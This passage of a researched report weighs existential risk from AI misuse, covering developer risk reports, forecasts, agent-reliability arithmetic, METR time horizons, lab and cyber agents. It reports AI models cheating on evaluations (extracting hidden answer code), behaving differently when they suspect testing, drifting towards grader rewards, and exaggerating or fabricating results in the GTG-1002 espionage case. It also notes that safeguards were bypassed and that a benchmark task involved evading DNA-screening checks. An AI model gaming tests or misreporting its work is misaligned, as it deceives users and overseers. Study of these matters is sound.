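To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people sent during the eleven months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

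Although the review found no attack, Anthropic raised its February rating for known weapons from very low to low. This was reasonable, because the February estimate had assumed that the classifiers were running wherever they should have been and had not considered the feedback platforms. A gap that large went unnoticed for eleven months, so there may well be others, as Anthropic admitted. This illustrates Bostrom's point that an estimate of a very small risk may be wrong because the analysis is flawed.

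In the review, staff read only the conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged as dangerous, so they could not tell how many dangerous ones it had missed. An attacker who split a project into harmless-looking questions would have been the hardest to find. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that most conversations were short, which would have limited how much anyone could learn from a single one.

The August report rated both weapons risks low, again with more doubt about novel weapons. The rating for misalignment also rose to low. Neither of the two ratings that went up rose above low, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, so the final labels alone don't show how much had gone wrong.

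Anthropic had also rewritten its CB-2 threshold, which used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons. The new version covers a model that could substitute for scarce experts. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. By August, it thought its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new definition. That finding would probably have put them over the old threshold.

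One argument for the new wording is that almost any good research tool helps a biologist to some extent, and a threshold that every capable model crosses cannot guide decisions about the most dangerous models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his discussion of the August document, Mowshowitz accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. A state programme that already employs leading specialists would not need a substitute for them, but it could still become more dangerous if a model let them work several times as fast.

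Outside scrutiny of the Risk Reports has been uneven. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This finding shows why a company's own ratings need checking, though it does not imply that the weapons sections were also wrong. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report, but according to The Next Web, it had not asked for one in August.

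### What independent assessors and forecasters think

A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for governments. According to the report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The report adds that it is hard to know how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment, still hold attackers back.

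Independent tests of safeguards are less reassuring than the developers' own ratings. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. It did much better on safe requests, answering 99% of them correctly. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tried.

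Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that official assessments are too optimistic about capabilities as well. They think the assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully did complex chemical work to make a bomb, although he was not a chemist.

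The example is good evidence that people without specialist training can do difficult laboratory work, but it is less persuasive about pandemics. A bomb-maker quickly learns whether a mixture explodes and does not need to improve on a known explosive, whereas someone developing a new disease could not easily learn whether it would spread among people. Brent and McKelvey's argument therefore applies more to CB-1 than to CB-2.

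In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if a model could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most experts had expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The median fell back to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that developers would protect their models and that companies selling synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

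| Expert forecast | Annual chance | Chance over ten years, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Model matches top virologists | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is large, but both figures are experts' estimates. The experts answered before the Active Site trial showed that models with high test scores might give novices little help in a laboratory. Some might now choose a lower figure because of the trial, while others might choose a higher one because stronger models have since appeared.

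The forecast also concerns an event far smaller than extinction. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill one person in 80,000. The survey cannot show what share of such epidemics would threaten civilisation, so any estimate of that risk based on its 1.5% figure would be a guess.

### Does "not shown" mean "no risk"?

Nobody has publicly shown that a current model could enable someone to cause human extinction. This does not prove that misuse poses no existential risk today, but some good evidence supports that conclusion. Experts find models poor at inventing novel biological threats, most novices using models from 2025 failed at basic laboratory work, and an attacker would still have to reach isolated communities. An attacker would have to overcome all of these obstacles to cause extinction.

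A lack of successful demonstrations is not enough to support the conclusion. If ten expert teams each tried to produce a workable plan with a model and all ten failed, each team's true chance of success could still be as high as about 26%, assuming the teams were independent and equally likely to succeed. With a 26% chance each, all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Reducing that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Anthropic's weapons panels were far smaller, and even 300 failures by volunteers would be weak evidence about what a determined group could do with years to spend.

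Researchers also cannot test the final steps of an attack, so every conclusion relies on substitutes such as written questions, written plans and harmless organisms. These substitutes, like the Active Site trial, can be easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others.

As written tests become too easy for the models, assessors have to rely mostly on the judgement of a few experts. At the same time, models are becoming able to produce plans that take longer to check.

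Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model suspected it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This matters most for tests of whether a model will misbehave, but it could also affect weapons tests if a model recognised them and held back its best answers. There is no public evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back in this way.

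OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures in alignment tests "does not establish reliability" across settings. The same is true of tests for misuse. An assessor who has looked hard for a dangerous ability and not found it has good reason to lower the estimated risk, and should lower it further after a more realistic search. To lower it to zero, the assessor would need a reason why the ability could not exist, and no developer has claimed to have one.

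Crossing a threshold does not show that a model poses an existential risk either. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its ability to attack well-defended computer systems, but nobody has explained how these or other cyberattacks would stop humanity from ever recovering. In biology, users of a model that reached CB-2 would still have to make the weapon, avoid detection and defeat every attempt to contain it.

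Current models probably cannot supply the expertise needed to develop a pathogen that could end civilisation, and the people closest to being able to develop one would need a great deal that no chatbot provides. The present evidence does not show that there is no risk, and this judgement covers only particular models in late 2026. Graders' estimates of the work that Claude saved on comparable exercises nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months apart.

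## What would strong agency change?

People who use current models to plan an attack still have to choose each step, carry it out, notice what went wrong, and find money and helpers. Aum Shinrikyo failed at several of these tasks. A strong agent would take over much of this work. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) warned that growing capability and autonomy "may soon massively amplify AI's impact", including through malicious use. How far that applies to existential harm depends on which obstacles an agent would remove.

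### Six abilities and five limits

A lack of skill, labour, time, secrecy or coordination can limit attackers. Strong agency consists of several abilities, and each eases some of these limits more than others.

| Ability | Limits it eases most | What would still hold an attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over months | Skill, coordination | Plans that rest on wrong facts |
| Using tools | Skill, labour | Hands-on work that no available machine can do |
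| Recovering from error | Skill | Failures that give no visible sign |
| Getting resources | Labour, time | Payments and purchases leave records |
| Running many copies at once | Labour, time, secrecy | Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes |
| Persistence | Time | Experiments and deliveries take as long as before |

An agent's ability to recover from its own errors would do the most to reduce the skill an attacker needs. In the tests described earlier, models gave plausible but wrong advice, and users who knew the subject caught more of the mistakes. If an agent found and corrected its own mistakes, an attacker would not need to know the subject to catch them.

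GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what easing the skill limit might do. If AI raised the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty. The figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085), so even this large increase in risk mainly concerns global catastrophes and smaller disasters rather than existential harm.

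Many copies of an agent working at once could replace staff, leaving fewer people who might reveal a plot. Suppose a project needs 50 people, and each has a 2% chance per year of giving it away. The chance that it stays secret for three years is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. If agents did the work of 45 of them, the chance would rise to 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. These inputs are invented, and agents also create evidence, because the company that runs a model can keep records of what it does. But needing fewer people may be the largest change for a small group that wants to do what once took a state programme.

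Persistence matters because many attackers lose interest or nerve, and Ted Kaczynski's 17-year campaign was unusual. An agent could keep a project going through months of failure with little effort from its user, although it couldn't make cells grow faster.

The effect of strong agency on coordination is harder to judge. Aum's members were afraid to contradict their leader, and a team of agents would have no reason to be. But current models often develop an expert's unworkable idea instead of challenging it, and a hundred agents that did the same could work efficiently on a plan that would fail.

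Agents would also make ordinary attacks easier. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on practitioners' explanations of why biological attacks are rare, notes that help with planning and operations is just as useful to bombers. Most terrorists would probably use that help for bombings, which are simpler than biological attacks. This is some reassurance about biological attacks in general, but less about the few people who want to kill everyone, because they couldn't do so with any number of ordinary bombs.

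### The arithmetic of long projects

Suppose a project has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing the project is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. At 99% per step it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

An agent could raise its success rate per step from 90% to 99% by retrying failed steps, without getting better at first attempts. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, both attempts will fail only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

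| First-attempt success | Failures noticed and retried once | Success per step | Success over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 90% | 4% |
| 95% | None | 95% | 21% |
| 80% | All | 96% | 29% |
| 90% | Half | 94.5% | 18% |
| 90% | All | 99% | 74% |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% raises the chance of finishing to 21%. Keeping the 10% error rate but allowing one retry per step raises it to 74%. An agent that gets 80% of steps right on the first attempt and can retry finishes more often than one that gets 95% right and can't. On these assumptions, the ability to recover from errors matters more than accuracy on the first attempt.

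*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets the model complete projects ten times as long with the same chance of success, though it barely changes the score on a test of single steps.

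Researchers usually measure the length of an agent's tasks in time instead of steps. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a month's work has a 25% chance of finishing two months' work and about 1 chance in 4,000 of finishing a year's. Its time horizon at a 99% success rate would be about one-seventieth of a month's work, or a little over two hours.

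Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly than agents' did as tasks got longer. This may be because people are better at repairing failures, but pooling results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure probably falls as an agent gets further into a task, which would make very long projects more feasible than his first model implied.

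Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the chance of failure per minute is constant within each task. The long tasks that an agent finishes will mostly be easy ones, so its success rate will fall more slowly as tasks get longer, even though its chance of failure never drops as it works. Zhao therefore compared repeated attempts at the same task. In METR's older data, these attempts gave evidence against a falling failure rate for five leading models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Nobody yet knows whether an agent halfway through a long project is more likely to complete the rest.

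### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but the chance is often lower because whatever caused the failure is still there. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of them. If a retry works half the time instead of 90% of the time, success per step is 95%, and the chance of completing 30 steps falls from 74% to 21%.

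One mistake can also lead to others. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, and gave them both the numbers and the plan. When they put more errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, largely avoided it.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents, which tend to persist with a wrong hypothesis. One model completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% expected if failures were independent. The average over ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% or so that the same calculation gives. Success can therefore fall faster or more slowly with task length than this calculation predicts.

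An agent cannot retry a failed step if it hasn't noticed the failure. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), agents adapted to mistakes much better than an older model had, but struggled when they got no clear feedback. Software that fails usually gives an error message, but a biological experiment may look successful even when its result is worthless.

Each retry of physical work can also use up materials and weeks of time, and some steps, such as releasing a weapon, may alert the police on the first attempt. David Manheim said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that AI can't get around the parts of the work that "require physical checking". He hoped laboratories would refuse to let AI systems do things nobody understood.

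There is a way to catch some errors before anyone acts on them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a puzzle about moving discs between pegs into more than a million single moves. For each move, their system collected answers from separate agents until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k. If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

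pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each agent is right 90% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the group gets each step right 99.86% of the time, which would give it a 96% chance of completing 30 steps. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models. A group of agents can therefore be far more reliable than any one of them.

This voting method needs small steps that someone has defined in advance, and the right answer at each step must be more likely than any wrong one. It also works badly if the agents share the same errors, because when every copy of a model makes the same factual error, the vote will confirm it. A puzzle with fixed rules meets these conditions, but an attempt to invent a weapon would not come with a list of correct steps.

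### RAND's requirements when people are the attackers

RAND's four requirements describe what an AI would need to cause extinction. When people misuse AI, they and their agents have to meet all four between them.

A person who wants everyone dead supplies the objective, but an agent would still have to accept it and keep pursuing it if that person lost heart, was arrested or died. At present a plot usually ends when the plotter gives up, so an agent's persistence could make a brief wish to kill everyone more dangerous.

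Strong agents could give a malicious user some control of physical systems. They could operate equipment connected to a network and pay people or companies to do the rest. This would help most with small projects that can use ordinary commercial services. It would help much less with nuclear weapons, which have strict safeguards, or with secretly producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of greenhouse gas.

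Persuasion and concealment seem easier for agents to provide. An agent could write to hundreds of people at once and give each a consistent, innocent explanation. Vermeer noted in Scientific American that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive. But a convincing explanation cannot hide a large factory or a change in the atmosphere from people who monitor for such things.

Strong agents are least likely to meet the requirement of continuing to operate after society collapses. Surviving without any people is much harder than completing a project with little help from a user. An agent that pays people to do physical work could no longer do so once the economy failed. It would also lose its computers, because they depend on electricity, cooling, chips, technicians and long supply chains, as Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out. To keep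 going, it would need robots that could run and repair power stations, data centres and one another.

Some attacks might not need anyone to continue them. Mirror bacteria could keep spreading on their own if the biologists who warned about them are right, and the most powerful greenhouse gases would stay in the air for centuries. Harms like these might continue even if the agent that helped cause them failed along with the power grid. Strong agency therefore adds most to the risk of extinction if it helps someone create a self-sustaining harm, which takes scientific ability as well as persistence.

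### Could a person supply the agency?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of existential risk from AI concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, engineering and persuasion. They make and carry out plans guided by a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith worries that such a system would seek power for itself, because power is useful for almost any goal.

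In misuse, the AI needs only the advanced capability, because a malicious person can supply the planning and the understanding of power. For example, an intelligence agency could have a system that is superb at cyberattacks and persuasion but never sets itself a goal. Officers could decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to setbacks, and the system could carry out each task. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no agency in Carlsmith's sense, and people did the years of planning and intelligence work behind it.

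If this is right, existential misuse could become possible before anyone builds a strong agent, and waiting for signs of autonomy before acting would be a mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* also treats human decisions as a source of existential risk in their own right. It names biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main near-term dangers and places faster weapons research and automated military command further off.

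A person and an AI that jointly have all three properties may make up a larger system of the kind Carlsmith describes, but it still matters where the planning happens. Officers have to communicate, need salaries and can resign or inform on one another, so investigators have people to find. Officers' limited attention also restricts how many systems they can direct.

Existential misuse of AI does not, in principle, require strong agency. Capability plus malice can be enough, and nuclear weapons show that a tool without agency can threaten millions of people. But when people have to supply the planning and labour, the attackers who can do so are mostly states and large organisations, which usually have the most to lose. An AI with strong agency would supply both, giving the same reach to people with few followers and little patience. This could greatly increase the number of people able to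 attempt existential misuse.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Sceptics reply that intelligence alone would not let even a very intelligent system do much, because power also takes money, allies, equipment and other people's obedience. A brilliant chemist in a prison cell cannot make anything, and the cleverest person in a country rarely runs it. Live Science's article argues that in most scenarios a dangerous machine would stop if people cut its electricity, cooling or network connection.

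This objection works well against stories in which an AI wins by thinking alone, but less well against strong agency, which includes the ability to turn intelligence into money and hired help. Switching off the machine also requires knowing which machine it is, and in a case of misuse its owner would try to protect it. Once an attacker has released a disease, switching off the computers that helped would not stop the disease from spreading.

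Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have long questioned predictions of environmental catastrophe, think the debate has paid too much attention to extinction and too little to plausible catastrophes. They find it odd that RAND's hypothetical AI could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet but could not make more nuclear warheads. Scarce fissile material might explain this, but they are right that the result depends heavily on how much industrial control one assumes the AI has.

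The same writers doubt claims that AI may soon act on its own motives, but they accept that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage in human hands. Their scepticism is therefore mainly about independent machines and extinction, and does not rule out misuse that causes a global catastrophe.

Extinction would also require many defences to fail: safeguards on the model, the police, public health systems and finally the isolation of remote communities. If four defences each failed 10% of the time, independently, all four would fail once in 10,000 attempts. But a war or a collapsing government could weaken all of them together. If such a crisis coincided with 5% of attempts and gave each defence a 50% chance of failing, all four would fail in at least 0.3% of attempts (0.05 × 0.5⁴). That is about 30 times the independent rate, even if each defence still failed only 10% of the time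 on average.

The sceptics are right that extinction is much less likely if many defences must fail than if only one must. How much less likely depends on whether one cause can defeat several defences. Capable agents might be such a cause if they helped an attacker work on all the defences at once.

### What would mark the threshold?

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous agent or deployed a pathogen. Any of these would be a clear sign, but it would come very late. Harmless projects could give earlier warning, because they require most of the same abilities:

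- An agent completes varied projects that would take a skilled team months, and the records show that people rarely stepped in.
- It finds mistakes that produced no error message, including some of its own from weeks before.
- It earns enough to pay for its computing, hires people for physical tasks and replaces those who leave.
- It runs experiments in an automated laboratory, and recognises when a result that looks good is wrong.
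- Groups of agents catch one another's errors instead of repeating them.
- It does all this nine times out of ten, since a 50% success rate on each part of a project soon multiplies to almost nothing.

These signs are unlikely to appear together. An agent might manage money well long before it could judge an experiment. A user with laboratory training could judge the experiment themselves, so the agent would be strong enough for a biologist but useless to a novice. Developers who set capability thresholds have to choose a cutoff, even though the ability probably increases gradually.

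The length of the project also matters. With 99% success per step, an agent has a 74% chance of completing 30 steps but only a 5% chance of completing 300. The same agent could therefore be well above the reliability needed for a modest attack and far below that needed for the long research project that a new pathogen might require.

Agents could also become dangerous while they still fail too often for any business to buy them. If 20 attackers each had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 56%. That chance would be lower if the attackers all relied on the same model and failed for the same reason, or if the police learned from the early failures how to find the other attackers.

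## How close are today's agents to strong agency?

Today's best agents can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. They do much worse on work that calls for judgement, and in biology they still depend on people to load machines and handle materials. Agents come closest to strong agency in cyberattacks, because nearly every step happens on a computer and they can often tell at once whether a step worked.

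### Measuring agents in hours of human work

Most claims about how far agents have come are based on the time horizons that METR publishes and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To measure how long most of the tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each agent six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

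The figure describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Repairing a complicated program can't be divided up this way, because each attempt depends on what the last one revealed.

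In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its horizon at 80% success at only about four hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart using it cannot show whether a system is reliable. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short.

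The two published figures do allow a rough estimate. METR's curve relates success to the logarithm of the human time. If it passes through 80% at 4 hours and 50% at 16 hours, the chance of finishing a task of t hours is

1 ÷ (1 + t/16).

The table compares this curve with the simpler model from Ord's first analysis, in which the chance of failure is the same for every hour of work.

| Task length in human time | METR's type of curve | Constant failure rate |
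|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 0.8% | practically zero |

The last two rows of both columns extrapolate far beyond the data, and the model's true horizon may have been longer than 16 hours. The columns agree closely on short tasks but differ almost a hundredfold on a month's work, so good results on short tasks can't show which is right. Even on the more generous curve, an agent at this level would fail more than 90% of month-long projects if nobody helped.

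### Why METR needed longer tasks

METR warns on its tracker that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it was running out of tasks that agents fail. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66.

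The longest tasks have another weakness. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes that METR has more often had to guess how long these tasks take people, because paying a professional for days of work that may fail is expensive.

The same increase in the horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty does rise steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that part of the early growth in METR's chart required less progress than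 recent growth of the same proportion.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. By cheating, METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden shortcut instead of doing the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

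The same habit would make an agent less useful to an attacker. A faked result can get past a program, but the next physical step of a project will fail if it depends on that result. If an agent reported success to satisfy its user, a novice could spend months building on a step that had never worked.

METR replaced its old chart in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week, about 40 hours, is at the top of the range Cotra forecast in January, when she expected about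 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month's work after two more doublings, in the summer of 2027, and a year's work after between five and six, around the summer of 2028. Both horizons would still be for well-defined software tasks, and if METR's usual 50% rate applies, the agents would fail half the tasks of that length.

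Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

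Part of the reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because it may take years to prove right. Developing a weapon that nobody has made before would involve many such choices.

### From tests to real work

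Two AI companies have published figures on how agents handle real projects, which are less tidy than tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. Between March and October 2026, their success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

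Agents' success rates depended heavily on the kind of work: 79% for monitoring a model's training, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Naam used the companies' data to calculate horizons for real work at 80% success, and got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The horizons that forecasters infer from general test scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction for this, the test-based horizons would still be three or four times as long as Naam's.

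Naam's figure of 16 minutes already allows for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. This makes the comparison with METR's well-defined tasks fairer, but an attacker would still have to deal with these problems, because a secret project would be full of unclear tasks and broken equipment. However, Naam's argument that progress in real work is slow is less convincing for longer tasks, where a rise from 13% to 35% in seven months is fast, even from a low base.

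A larger budget has not yet enabled an agent to do the work of a research team either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's comparison of agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 worth would have produced a gain of about 4%. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. Agents were better value than people only for small improvements. GPT-5.6 Sol and later models might do better.

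An agent given little more than a goal also needs to understand what the goal means. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says OpenAI's latest model can solve extremely hard problems, but he thinks it is bad at working out what the user wanted and tends to drift from its assignment towards whatever an automated grader would reward. This is one blogger's judgement, though it fits what METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent misunderstands a ten-minute task, the user can ask again, but on a project of several months it might already have spent the project's money.

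### Agents in the biology laboratory

In biology, agents can already do much of the computer work for an experiment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. The agents had to design pieces of DNA that a supplier could make, disguise a sequence from suppliers' checks, and write instructions for a laboratory robot. A program marked the answers.

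For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience attempted the same tasks without AI.

| Task | Average score of the experts | Agents' results |
|---|---|---|
| Designing pieces of DNA | 33% | One model scored 100% |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 22% | The agents' weakest task |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | Two models scored 100% |

Every model beat the median expert on every task. The experts earned $200 per task and had at most five hours for each. They spent 175 hours on about 35 attempts, so on average they used nearly all of the time allowed, and some might have succeeded with more. Some of their errors were in programming rather than biology. The comparison shows that agents are fast and good at a combination of skills that few biologists have, but not that they are better than biologists in general.

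The second of the three tasks, on which the agents did worst, is the most informative about strong agency. Published instructions cover the other two, but nobody has published a method for this one, so the agents had to work something out themselves. Several leading models refused to attempt it, even though the researchers had worded the request to hide its purpose, which leaves less evidence about what the most capable models could do.

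Liu and colleagues also checked whether the robot instructions worked in a real laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, photographs of the robot and asked it to join harmless pieces of DNA. The model calculated the quantities and wrote the program. A human assistant told it where each material was, ran the program and passed on any error messages. The model fixed each error at the first attempt, and all three experiments succeeded. People bought the supplies, loaded the robot and carried out the tests that confirmed the result.

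The model did better in the real laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it didn't always check its work when left alone, whereas the human assistant kept sending the program back until it ran. This took no biological insight, and simple software could probably have done it. It would be much harder to replace a person for loading the robot or noticing that a sample had gone bad.

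In a RAND study, Lee and colleagues tested seven agents on biological design tools, which are specialised software. The agents could take the first steps with these tools, but the study didn't test whether they could design anything useful. RAND thinks researchers should now test that directly. A person would still have to decide what to design, judge the output and make it.

The longest biological project anyone has given an agent was Sequitur Research's simulation of several weeks of laboratory work. According to Turner, GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and then check its own results in two stages, without guidance. However, it had an advanced simulated facility with several supporting resources, which few attackers have. A simulated laboratory can also contain only the mishaps its designers thought of, while Aum Shinrikyo's scientists failed partly because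 of problems they didn't recognise.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported that they had connected GPT-5 to a real automated laboratory. Over several rounds the model designed more than 36,000 small reactions, studied the results and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. Staff prepared and loaded the materials. The robots could repeat one kind of experiment thousands of times, and each result was a number the model could use to judge its designs. Few projects that a terrorist might want would produce such clear feedback.

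### Cyber operations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

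The percentage makes the human operators seem less important than they were, because choosing a target is only one decision but the rest of the attack depends on it. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Still, a small team could run many operations at once, which is one of the main advantages strong agency would give an attacker.

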